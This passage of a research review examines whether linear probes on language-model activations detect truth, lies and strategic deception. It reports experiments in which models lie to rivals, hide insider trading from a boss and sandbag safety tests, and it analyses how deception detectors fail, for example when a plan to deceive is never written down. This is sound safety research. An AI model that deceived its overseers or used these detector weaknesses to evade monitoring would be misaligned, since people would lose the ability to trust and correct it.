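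The success of probes trained on sycophantic examples also doesn't show whether the model was lying. The user's answer conflicts with the model's first answer in every "lie" but in none of the honest examples, so a probe could succeed by detecting this conflict without reading what the model believes when it replies.

### How mixed training can succeed where single sets fail

Suppose a model represents truth along a direction *g* in two sets of statements. In the first set, truth also affects the activations along a second direction, *u*, and in the second set along a third, *v*. All three directions have length 1 and are at right angles. Measured from their average, the activations in the first set are

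a = τ·g + 3τ·u + 3z·v

As before, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The number *z* is unrelated to truth and varies randomly around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. In the second set, *u* and *v* swap places.

The class-mean direction for the first set is proportional to g + 3u. It gives statements in that set a score of 10τ, so it separates them perfectly. On the second set the score is

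(g + 3u)·(τ·g + 3z·u + 3τ·v) = τ + 9z

The random part outweighs the part that tracks truth, so the AUROC is only about 0.56. A probe trained on the second set does equally badly on the first. But when the training data include both sets, relying on *u* causes errors in the second set and relying on *v* causes errors in the first, while a probe along *g* alone makes no errors in either. The model represented truth along *g* the whole time, so the poor transfer did not show that it lacked a general truth direction.

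However, a successful mixed probe does not show that a general direction exists. If *g* is removed from both sets, they share no truth direction, but a probe along u + v gives a score of 3τ + 3z on each, for an AUROC of about 0.92.

| Training and test | With a shared direction | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Train on one set, test on the other | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Train on both, test on both | 1.00 | 0.92 |
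| Train on both, test on a third kind | 1.00 if it also uses *g* | 0.50 |

Only the third kind clearly distinguishes the two possibilities. Ying and colleagues tested their mixed probe on kinds that were in its training data, so its success is consistent with both possibilities. They also extracted five directions, at right angles to one another, that each worked across all kinds. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical claims to 1.00 on insider trading. But they fitted these directions to labels from every kind, so each could be a sum of narrower directions, as they note. The transfer among the five kinds of truth is better evidence of a shared direction, because those probes were not trained on labels from the kind they were tested on.

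To do well on both plain facts and expectation-inverted statements, the mixed probe has to score a true statement high when the user asks for a fact and low when the user asks the model to pretend. The probe therefore can't be measuring factual truth, and is closer to measuring whether the reply is what the user asked for.

### Measuring the similarity of two probes

The usual way to compare two probes is the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Ying and colleagues object that this counts all 8,192 dimensions of the activations equally, although nearly all the variation in their data lies along fewer than 100 or 200. Two probes can differ greatly in dimensions where activations barely vary and still give almost the same scores. The researchers therefore use the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights the comparison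 by Σ, the covariance matrix of the test activations:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)]

Two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 9)/10, or −0.8, so they look almost opposed. But if the activations have variance 1 in the first dimension and 0.0001 in the second, and the two dimensions are uncorrelated, the probes' Mahalanobis cosine is 0.9991/1.0009, or about 0.998.

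Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. Most ordinary cosines were near zero, even for pairs such as definitional and empirical truth, where transfer was almost perfect. Nearly orthogonal probes are therefore weak evidence that a model represents truth separately for each task.

The 98% is less surprising than it sounds. The formula's numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores on the test data, so the formula gives the correlation between those scores. One probe was trained on the test domain and is nearly perfect there, so any probe whose scores correlate strongly with it will also rank the examples well. The measure explains why a probe transferred, but it can't be used to predict how a probe will do on a new kind of lie, because calculating it requires a good probe for that lie.

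### Removing and adding truth directions

Ying and colleagues also erased everything that a linear probe could use to separate true from false statements of one kind, then trained new probes on the other kinds. The new probes still worked perfectly on their own kind but did no better than chance on the erased kind. They sometimes still transferred to the remaining kinds and sometimes failed completely. This supports the "spectrum" in the paper's title, in which some truth directions work for many kinds of statement, some for a few, and some for only one.

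To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers added each one to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as it answered 1,024 factual questions. They then measured the change in the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the correct answer and a wrong one. Directions specific to one kind raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 1.05. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which multiplies the odds by about 0.93. The effects were smallest where the model initially preferred the wrong answer, so the specific directions mostly reinforced answers that were already right.

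Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may have harmed the factual answers because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy. The sycophancy direction harmed them even more. By Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use, the direction that works best as a probe across all kinds of truth and lying therefore has the weaker claim to be a belief, at least for factual questions.

### Sycophancy before and after chat training

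Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into a chat model that follows instructions. Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth and tested them on sycophantic lies in the base and chat versions of several models. For Llama 70B and 8B, the AUROC was 0.74 in both base versions, compared with 0.62 in the 70B chat version and 0.59 in the 8B chat version. The probe directions for sycophancy were also more similar to those for the other kinds in the base models.

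The size of the difference depends on how strongly the researchers penalized large weights when training the probes. In the two pairs of Qwen models, the directions became less similar after post-training only with a much stronger penalty. The detailed comparison of the Llama models also used the stronger penalty, which may be why its 0.62 is higher than the 0.55 in the main experiment.

Ying and colleagues suggest that this change in geometry may explain why chat models are more sycophantic than base models. The change could explain why probes for factual truth miss sycophancy in chat models, but it is less clear why it would make the models more sycophantic. The experiment did not alter the geometry to see whether the answers changed. Post-training may instead have taught the models to defer to users and so produced the separate representation. Even the base models' 0.74 is too low for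 a reliable detector.

### The evidence for separate directions

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, used probes to predict whether a model's own answers were correct. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ten datasets, which included trivia, common sense, mathematics and film reviews. The probes read the activation at the words that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The probes worked well within a dataset. On trivia questions, for example, the AUROC for Mistral-7B-Instruct was 0.85, against 0.75 for the best method based only on the model's output scores.

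Most probes also did better than chance on other datasets, but they rarely beat the output scores there. The exceptions were mainly datasets that require similar skills, such as recalling facts or applying common sense. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several "skill-specific" ways of representing truthfulness.

The measure of transfer was generous because it counted an AUROC of 0.2 as 0.8, in case the signal had reversed. That makes the poor results more convincing. But a probe that performs no better than the output scores may still use different information, since the two could catch different errors.

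*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) studied seven datasets, mainly with Qwen 2.5 7B. Probes transferred among sets of general-knowledge questions, but transferred poorly between those sets and the biology and mathematics sets. Most pairs of probes had an ordinary cosine similarity below 0.5, and pairs with higher similarity tended to transfer better (r = 0.59). *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compared correctness directions for three sets of questions in five models and found no cosine similarity above 0.31.

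Ying and colleagues object to the ordinary cosine, and it is also unclear what counts as a low value. Two random directions in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 1/√3584, or 0.017. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore much higher than expected for unrelated directions, although probes may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to truth.

Azizian and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on the seventh, where it did substantially worse than a probe trained on the seventh itself. Replacing the linear probe with a set of small neural networks did not help. Combining the directions from the other six datasets did not produce a good probe for the seventh either.

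The failure to combine directions does not rule out a shared one. Suppose six probes have the directions *g* + 3*u*₁ to *g* + 3*u*₆, where *g* and the *u*'s are unit vectors at right angles to each other. Their average is *g* plus an unrelated component of length 3/√6, or about 1.22, which is longer than *g*. Azizian and colleagues also found that one probe trained on all seven datasets did about as well as the sum of seven separate probes. They take this as evidence that the directions barely overlap, since overlapping ones should interfere. But if the probes shared *g*, adding them would reinforce it, so the result is consistent with both views.

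A larger difference is that both studies tested whether the model had made a mistake, not whether it was lying. A belief probe should give a sincere mistake a high score, because the model believes it. A probe that predicts mistakes may instead detect how uncertain the model is or how hard the question looks, and these could easily be represented differently in arithmetic and trivia. If so, the failure to transfer is much less of a problem for belief probes. The distinction between mistakes and lies isn't absolute, though, because Orgad and colleagues also found cases where the right answer could be identified from the activations even though the model usually gave a wrong one.

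### A kind of lie missing from the training data

Suppose developers train a probe on every kind of lie they know, and a model then tells a new kind. If there is one general truth direction and the training data are varied enough to isolate it, the probe should detect the new lie about as well as the old ones. If each task has its own direction, the probe should do little better than chance unless the new lie resembles one in the training data. The spectrum hypothesis is consistent with either result or anything in between, depending on which directions the new lie shares with the old ones, so it is hard to refute until someone can predict which kinds of lie share directions.

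The number of training sets may matter a great deal. In the averaging example, going from six sets to 40 would reduce the unwanted component from 1.22 to 3/√40, or about 0.47, which is less than half the length of *g*. This could help reconcile Azizian and colleagues' result with that of Liu and colleagues (2024), who, according to Poulis and colleagues, found better transfer to new tasks after training on more than 40 datasets.

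Performance also depends on what the mixture contains. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* started with a training set of plain and negated facts, then added one new topic and questions that the model had been told to answer incorrectly. The AUROC rose from 0.885 to 0.976 on falsehoods told by role-played characters, none of whom were in the training data.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a more mixed result for lies that Llama-3.3-70B produced itself. Probes trained on all but one dataset and tested on the one left out had an average AUROC of 0.915. This average excludes a dataset in which the model falsely denies knowing the answers to hazardous questions. An existing probe, trained on honest and dishonest instructions, had an AUROC of 0.12 on these denials at layer 20. A probe trained the same way at the middle layer ranked the denials well, but it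 flagged none of them at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers.

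## Role-play and prescribed answers: when truth and the expected reply coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone* offers a simpler explanation than a model hiding the truth for some cases in which a probe ranks the model's answers almost exactly backwards, as one did with the false denials of hazardous knowledge. If the model had to answer truthfully in every training example, the probe may have learned to read the answer that the situation called for. It will then be wrong about the truth wherever the model has to lie.

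### A secret for allies and rivals

In the experiment, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for its value. The model has to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a single letter, and the code changes with every prompt (L for 0 and K for 1, say), so neither answer is tied to one letter. Some models were given this rule as an instruction. Others learned it through reinforcement learning, which usually gave them 1.5 points for lying to a rival and took away 2 for telling a rival the truth.

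The probe reads the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. It is trained only on ally trials and has two possible targets, the true value of the bit and the answer the rules prescribe.

| Trial | In the training and validation data? | True value | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally asks, flag is 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Ally asks, flag is 1 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
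| Rival asks, flag is 0 | No | 0 | 1 |
| Rival asks, flag is 1 | No | 1 | 0 |

Validating the probe on new ally trials can't show which of the two targets it has learned, because the targets coincide on those trials (the top half of the table).

Training uses only activations and labels. On ally trials these are the same for both targets, so training a probe of truth and training a probe of the prescribed answer produce the same weights. Now take the probe's scores on rival trials. Let s₁ be its score on a random trial where the bit is 1, and s₀ its score on a random trial where the bit is 0. Leaving ties aside,

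AUROC for truth = P(s₁ > s₀)

When a rival asks, a bit of 1 goes with a prescribed answer of 0, so the two groups change places:

AUROC for the prescribed answer = P(s₀ > s₁) = 1 − AUROC for truth

A truth AUROC of 0.006 is therefore the same finding as a prescribed-answer AUROC of 0.994. Ties count half on both sides, so they don't affect this result. The identity follows from the labels alone, so it holds for every model, and we can't use it to tell which target a particular probe follows.

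### Recovering the truth from the same activations

The remedy resembles the one for negation. The author trained new probes on ally and rival trials together, with the true bit as the label, so that a probe of the prescribed answer would make errors. Both kinds of probe then had to rank the same held-out rival trials, using activations from the final layer:

| Model | False answers to rivals | Truth AUROC, trained on allies | Truth AUROC, trained on both |
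|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward training, average of three runs | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward training | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction only | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward training with smaller steps and batches | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, reward training | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The last two models gave every rival the same answer whatever the bit was, so that answer was false about half the time only by chance. Their ally-trained probes mostly followed the truth, so a probe trained on truthful answers doesn't always reverse. When a model lies to every rival, however, the prescribed answer is also the answer it gives, so a reversed probe may just be detecting the coming reply.

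The mixed data contained about twice as many examples, and no comparison used equal numbers, so the results do not show how much of the improvement came from separating the two targets. They do show that the true bit was still readable in the activations. The records do not include the mixed probes' scores on held-out ally trials.

The mixed probe is not the old one with its sign flipped, since the cosine between the two directions at the final layer was 0.53 to 0.59 in four reward-trained models. The activations must also contain more than the speaker and the prescribed answer, because the true bit is the exclusive or of those two, as in the "Banana" case, and a linear probe can't compute it from them alone.

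In the models whose probes reversed, the ally-trained probe was perfect at some earlier layers. In one Gemma run it began to fail around layer 26 of 42. This fits the results for the Alice and Bob models, where probes also did best in the middle layers.

The most serious limitation is that the prompt states the bit, so the mixed probe may be reading a copy of the input. In another version, the model had to compute the bit, for example from the lengths of two queues and a rule for comparing them. With an instructed Gemma model, the mixed probe scored at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. So the probe could read a value that the model had computed. But no model in this version lied to rivals reliably, so the most interesting case, in which a model lies about a bit it has computed, remains untested.

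The mixed probe also does poorly on Herrmann and Levinstein's criterion of use. Adding its direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In the instructed version, adding it at layer 32 moved the share of truthful answers to rivals between 37% and 52% on trials where the bit was 1, while the ally-trained direction moved it between 16% and 93%. The ally-trained probe is worse at detecting truth but had more influence on the answer, as one would expect if it reads the reply the model is about to give. However, the experiment added the same shift on every trial, so it could not separate use of the true bit from a push towards one answer.

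### A change in the probe or in the activations

Researchers who compare prompts often train a new probe for each one. If the results differ, the activations may have changed, or training may have produced a different probe direction.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* separates these possibilities by testing 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals on Llama-3.1-8B. New probes trained on ally trials under each wording had truth AUROCs on rival trials from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained under a reference wording and applied unchanged to the other 14, never had an AUROC below 0.875. Under one wording, the new probe and the fixed one both classified every held-out ally trial correctly, yet they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials. Most of the apparent reversal in the model's representation of truth therefore came from retraining the probe.

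The activations also changed. When the model played the same 400 games under each wording, its activations in the early layers moved about equally far from the reference on ally and rival trials. From layer 16 on, they moved further on rival trials under all 14 wordings. At layer 32, the average shift was 36% of the activation's length for rivals and 24% for allies. The fixed probe kept working because these shifts did not reverse the order of its scores.

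But a fixed probe isn't always better. Mixed probes trained on stated bits fell to an AUROC as low as 0.282 when the reward-trained Gemma had to infer the bit, while probes trained on the inference task reached 1.000 by layer 24. The author recommends reporting results from both kinds of probe.

The clearest example of how far a direction can depend on wording comes from a study of a different property. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined probes meant to show whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers build these probes by taking the difference between average activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and on prompts that read like ordinary use, the same method Marks and Tegmark used for truth. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and used all 36 pairings around identical task texts.

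Two directions from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. With different pairs of wordings, the average was 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. More examples under one wording would therefore give a very stable direction, but it would still depend on the wording. The scores changed too, which a low ordinary cosine does not guarantee, as Ying and colleagues pointed out. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between model size and how well the probe worked ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, depending on the wording. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8% of the variation in the results.

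Noël notes that researchers use the same construction for truthfulness, but did not test any truth probes. A truth direction may be less sensitive to wording, since truth is easier to define than test recognition. Still, the within-wording cosine of 0.9995 is a reason not to take a truth direction's stability under one prompt as a sign that it will hold under others.

### Models that play historical figures

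Role-play separates truth from the expected reply more naturally than a secret bit does. A model playing Charles Darwin in 1882 should say that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, a common belief at the time but a false one. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tests models in 15 such roles, ten historical figures and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Each role has 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. If a model takes over the character's beliefs, its readings should rise only on the first set.

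They put models into these roles with a descriptive prompt, with up to 32 biographical questions and answers, or by fine-tuning on 300 replies in character. They also used Open Character Training, a longer procedure that trains a model on a written description of the character's outlook and on the model's descriptions of itself in the role. For comparison, they included emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes a model malicious in general.

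The probes were logistic regressions on Marks and Tegmark's plain sentences. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the average false sentence had 0 and the average true one 1. They also had the model assert each claim, challenged it, and recorded whether it stood by the claim, and they asked other questions whose answers depended on the claim. For Llama 3.3 70B, they report:

| Training | Rise in probe reading | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
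|---|---|---|---|
| Replies in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After fine-tuning on replies in character, the model identified as the character in 98% of answers, but readings for the character's false beliefs averaged only 0.43, compared with 0.86 for statements that were true both then and now. Prompts and biographical facts also left readings for period beliefs close to those for other falsehoods. The researchers conclude that ordinary role-play changes a model's answers but hardly changes what it represents as true, while emergent misalignment changes both. Open Character Training falls between the two.

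The table's comparison with emergent misalignment is uneven because the 0.28 figure covers only the two kinds of falsehood whose probe readings rose most, denials of historical atrocities and praise for those responsible, while the role-play figures cover all the period beliefs. The misaligned models also kept defending falsehoods of every kind, including plain factual errors on which the probe reading barely moved. Much of their persistence may therefore come from a general tendency to stick to their answers.

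Retraining the probe also affected the results here. Fine-tuning had rotated the truth direction (in the misaligned Llama, its cosine with the original was about 0.58), so the researchers trained a new probe on each fine-tuned model. For emergent misalignment, the original probe showed a rise at least as large as the new one did. For Open Character Training, both probes gave higher readings for the character's false beliefs. The model also more often denied modern truths that the character would have rejected, but only the new probe gave lower readings for them.

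### Can the role-play probe be trusted?

The researchers trained their probes on raw text but applied them to text in chat format, so they checked whether the probes still ranked plain true sentences above false ones in that format. The AUROC was 0.92 at layer 56 of Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 at layer 24 of Qwen 3 8B, but it was at chance at layers 24 to 30 of Llama.

This check supports the readings from layer 56, but some of the results come from layer 30. The rise of 0.12 for Open Character Training matches a figure the researchers give elsewhere for layer 30, while their figure for layer 56 is 0.20. Their finding that statements with higher readings were more likely to survive a challenge also relies on layer 30. The check tested the change from raw text to chat, but not the change from an ordinary chat to one with a role.

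In a control at layer 30, the biographical facts reduced the readings for a character's beliefs by 0.88 less than the readings for other falsehoods. With facts about other characters, the difference was 0.67, about three-quarters as large, so the effect is only partly specific to the character.

The researchers acknowledge that their probes may track coherence, or how likely a statement is to appear in text, instead of belief. This matters especially for the finding that role-play hardly changed the readings. If a probe measures how common a claim is in text generally, its reading will stay much the same in any role, even if the model's belief changes. If it measures how likely the claim is in the current context, playing Darwin ought to raise the reading for the aether more than slightly, so the small rise counts against this second possibility.

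There is better evidence that the truth probe was not reading what the character would say. Another probe was 95% accurate at separating beliefs the character would hold from falsehoods the character would reject, but its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. The truth probe gave the two sets similar average scores, −1.10 for the beliefs and −0.97 for the rejected falsehoods.

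### Readings that reverse during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind found much larger changes in role-play. They trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to tell correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions, then told the model that it was opposite day and that it should reverse its answers. The probes' readings on new factual questions reversed too, so the probes had probably learned which answer the model was supposed to give.

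They added examples from opposite day to the training data, which separated truth from the prescribed answer much as the mixed ally and rival data had. The new probe was more robust, but it still reversed in longer conversations. In one, the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The probe stayed accurate on general science questions but reversed on questions about the conversation's topic. The same happened in a conversation about whether the model is conscious, though the right answers there are more open to dispute.

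When a script had two copies of a model argue for and against their own consciousness, the probe readings switched with the speaker. A science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had little effect on the readings. Lampinen and colleagues therefore attribute the changes to the role the model is playing rather than to its knowledge or beliefs changing.

These findings and those about historical figures may conflict less than they seem to. The DeepMind probes read the "Yes" or "No" in the model's own reply, where the answer that suits the role should be easiest to detect. In the historical study, the statement appeared in the user's message. This difference can't fully explain the conflict, because the historical study found similar results with the statement in the model's reply. The models, topics and conversations also differed.

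### Three explanations of a changed reading

Suppose a probe gives a claim about chakras a low score at the start of a conversation and a high score at the end. The model may have come to believe the claim, it may now represent truth along a different direction, or the probe may have been reading something else all along, such as the reply expected of the model. Each explanation suggests different tests:

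| Explanation | What to test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The belief changed | Questions outside the role that depend on the claim | The model reasons from the claim and stands by it |
| The encoding of truth moved | Unrelated facts in the same conversation | The old probe fails on them, and a new probe trained on them works |
| The probe had learned something else | Cases where truth and the expected reply differ | The score follows the expected reply |

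Researchers need to train the new probe for the second test on facts about which the model's belief is not in doubt. If they trained it on the chakra claims with the correct labels, it would rank those claims correctly even if the model had changed its mind, because training would reverse the probe's direction.

In the DeepMind conversations, the old probe still worked on unrelated facts, so the model's encoding of truth had not changed for every subject. The probe's readings switched at every turn of an argument, which is hard to reconcile with a change of belief. The probe most likely tracked the expected reply, although the encoding could have changed for the disputed topic alone.

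Context can also change a belief for good reason. If a caption describes four children playing in some water, a reader should become more confident that the children are wet. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether probe scores respond to context in this way, using Llama 2 and OLMo models. The scores generally responded to relevant premises, but they often also changed after unrelated premises or random characters, which should not change a belief. A changed score is therefore weak evidence of a changed belief unless an irrelevant text of similar length has less effect. The researchers also moved a premise's activations along the probe's direction, which tended to change the score of the following statement. This suggests that the model uses the direction when it draws inferences.

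*How Context Shapes Truth* comes closer to measuring a shift in the encoding. It told four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters to support or reject a statement, with and without a relevant text. For each statement, it subtracted the activation for the false response from that for the true one, then measured the angle between the vector obtained with the text and the one obtained without it. The two vectors were roughly at right angles in early layers and became closer in direction in the middle ones. In later layers the angle levelled off or grew again, depending on the data. The angle was larger when the text contradicted what the model knew than when the text agreed with it. In the final layer of the Llama model, a contradictory text turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than random or unrelated text did. Context also tended to lengthen the vector, most clearly in the middle layers.

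If a class-mean direction turned in this way by an angle θ, a probe fitted without context would keep a fraction cos θ of its separation between true and false statements, ignoring any change in the direction's length. It would keep half at 60 degrees and none at 90, and its ranking would reverse only above 90. The angles in that study are averages over individual statements, so they can't be applied directly to a probe, but they suggest that the probe's reading is more likely to weaken than to reverse.

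It is also unclear whether the angle concerns truth. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement reverses both of its vectors, which leaves their angle and the ratio of their lengths unchanged. The two measures would therefore be the same if every label were wrong. The measures show how context changes the difference between supporting a statement and rejecting it, and the prompt had told the model which to do. The researchers also found that probes could classify truth from the activations, and that shifting activations along these vectors reliably flipped the models' outputs. But shifting activations along a direction for the prescribed response would also affect the outputs.

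A probe can give the same scores whether the model's encoding of truth has moved or the probe is reading the expected reply. If true bits score high along a direction when an ally asks and low when a rival asks, it could be a truth direction that reverses with the speaker, or a direction for the prescribed answer. The mixed probe, trained on both kinds of speaker, helps because it ranks the rivals' true bits correctly. But like Ying and colleagues' mixed probe, it might combine narrower directions. A stronger test would apply it unchanged to a new kind of speaker, with a new rule for when the model should lie.

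## Deception detectors: testing without knowing what the model believes

To test a lie detector, researchers need replies that they know to be lies, and whether a reply is a lie depends on what the model believed at the time. In the ally and rival experiment, the prompt stated the secret bit. In other experiments, researchers have to infer the belief from the model's other behavior, and if they infer wrongly, they mislabel the reply in the test.

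Researchers who test deception detectors usually infer what the model believes by comparing two contexts. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes one part of Liars' Bench, a collection of model replies labelled honest or dishonest. In that part, a reply counts as a lie if someone told the model to deceive and it gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. In another part, a reply counts as a lie if the model claims the opposite of how it normally describes itself. Both rules assume that the model believes the same thing in both contexts.

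If that assumption fails, the test can give the wrong detector a higher score. Suppose 100 replies are labeled "lie", but in 20 of them the prompt had changed what the model believed, so the model was sincere. A perfect lie detector would flag only the other 80 and appear to miss a fifth of the lies, while a probe that only detected the instruction to deceive would flag all 100.

### A probe trained on deception

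Probes trained on plain facts had missed sycophantic lies, which is one reason to train on deception directly. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues did this with Llama 3.3 70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). One of their two training sets contained simple pairs in which the system prompt told the model to be either honest or dishonest. The other contained prewritten role-play transcripts in which the model's character lies. They scored each reply by averaging the probe's output over all the reply's tokens.

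Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probes in more realistic scenarios. In one, the model acts as a trading bot and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information. In another, the model deliberately does badly on safety tests. The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 across the test sets. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, the probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive replies. They still considered this too weak for a robust defence.

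Their caution makes sense if deception is rare. If 100 of 100,000 replies are deceptive, a probe that catches 95% of them flags 95, but with a 1% false-alarm rate it also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest replies. Only about 9% of the flagged replies would be deceptive. The 1% rate also applies to chat unrelated to deception, and honest replies about insider trading might well set off the probe more often.

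The labels in the training pairs match the instructions, so the probe may have learned to detect a request for dishonesty. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* compares eight earlier probes and notes that some developers call theirs deception probes even though they are effectively trained as lie detectors. It treats the choice of training data as the biggest difference between the eight probes.

The results also did not carry over well to another model. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained probes on the instructed pairs and tested them on the role-play transcripts, using Claude Haiku 3.5. With settings close to the original ones, the AUROC was 0.696, compared with the 0.964 reported for Llama. Using only the last token of each reply raised the best result to 0.816. This comparison covers only two models, so it doesn't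 show which one is the exception.

### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the labelled examples such tests require. (Chughtai also worked on the Llama probe.) Smith and colleagues want to detect strategic deception, a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Labelling a reply as strategically deceptive therefore requires knowing the model's goals as well as its beliefs.

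They compare this with research on animals. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then play in the garden. It may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, the second explanation becomes more likely. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything. A detector of strategic deception could be right to ignore such a model, but a test that labels the model's answers as deceptive would count this as a failure.

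A model that says something false in a scripted scene may not be trying to deceive anyone. MASK, a benchmark of honesty, uses system prompts that pressure a model to lie. In one, a secret service agent has to tell the President whether someone has broken into a secure facility. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but surrounded the denial with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice. It may have been writing fiction, much as an actor speaks a false line. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the person who wrote such a prompt most likely had, it often guessed AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. They concede that asking the question may have led the model to consider whether the scene was real.

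The insider-trading test is ambiguous in the same way, because the model plays a bot with an elaborate persona. The high scores could mean that the probe detects a deceptive character, regardless of whom the model thinks it is talking to. That may be enough for someone who only wants to catch misbehaving software, but the scores are weaker evidence that the probe would detect a model deceiving its developers for reasons of its own.

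A prompt may also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have this effect. In the MASK scenarios, telling it that it could stop role-playing almost always brought back its real identity. Smith and colleagues think the plain Qwen prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about itself, which would make "I am Qwen" a sincere mistake. But a determined liar would also stick to its story under questioning, so persistence alone can't show whether the claim is a lie or a mistake.

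| Case | Does the model believe its statement is false? | Is it trying to mislead someone? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to answer Alice wrongly | Unclear | Probably not |
| Plays the secret service agent | Probably | Unclear, if it takes the scene for fiction |
| Told that it is Qwen | Perhaps not | Perhaps not |
| Hides the insider tip from its boss | Probably | Unclear, for the same reason |

Even an answer that looks like a natural lie may have another explanation. In one Liars' Bench setting, the prompt contains a question about viruses, a statement that the right answer will help to build a biological weapon, and an instruction to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then told the user that it had done so on purpose. This was apparently a compromise between refusing and following the format, since a model trying to deceive the user would be unlikely to admit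 it immediately.

### Ways around the missing labels

One proposal is to detect statements the model knows are false, whether or not it intends to deceive. Examples of these are easier to produce, but the labels still depend on what the model believes, and role-play becomes even more confusing. If a model plays an honest character in a fictional scene, it is unclear whether statements that are true within the scene should count as false.

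Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and if that reasoning contains a plan to deceive, the answer can clearly be labeled deceptive. Smith and colleagues accept such labels for current models, which struggle to carry out complicated deception without writing it down. However, this method labels every unwritten deception as honest. A probe that only reacted to words about deceiving people would look perfect, and nobody could tell how well it would work on a model whose plan didn't appear in the text.

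Researchers can also train a belief into a model with synthetic documents, as Slocum and colleagues did, and then train the model to lie about that belief. They still have to verify that the model holds the belief, which brings back the problem of determining what a model believes. Training the model to hide the belief well removes much of the evidence for it. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect other behaviour. For example, a model might refuse to reveal what it believes about the user's gender, even though that belief changes its advice.

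They are also hopeful about AI agents that act in complex environments, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. In conversation alone, a researcher has only two conflicting statements and no obvious way to choose between them. But behaviour in natural settings has more possible explanations than behaviour in a constructed test, and current models may not deceive strategically in natural settings at all.

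The remaining option is to train a probe on simple lies and hope that it generalises to strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they argue that nobody could show that the probe had generalised without confirmed cases of strategic deception, and that a company would need such evidence before pausing a deployment because of a probe.

Even correct labels would not guarantee that a probe could detect deception. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often play discovered attacks, in which one piece moves aside to open a line for another, without containing any component that represents them. Deception could likewise be a pattern in a model's behavior without a common internal cause for a probe to find. Smith and colleagues offer this as a possibility, and they don't think language models work quite like the chess program.

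### Misleading with true statements

Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, uses an American court case to argue against Smith and colleagues' claim that detecting known falsehoods would catch all strategic deception. An examiner asked a witness, Mr Bronston, whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but it led the examiner to believe, falsely, that Bronston had never had a personal account.

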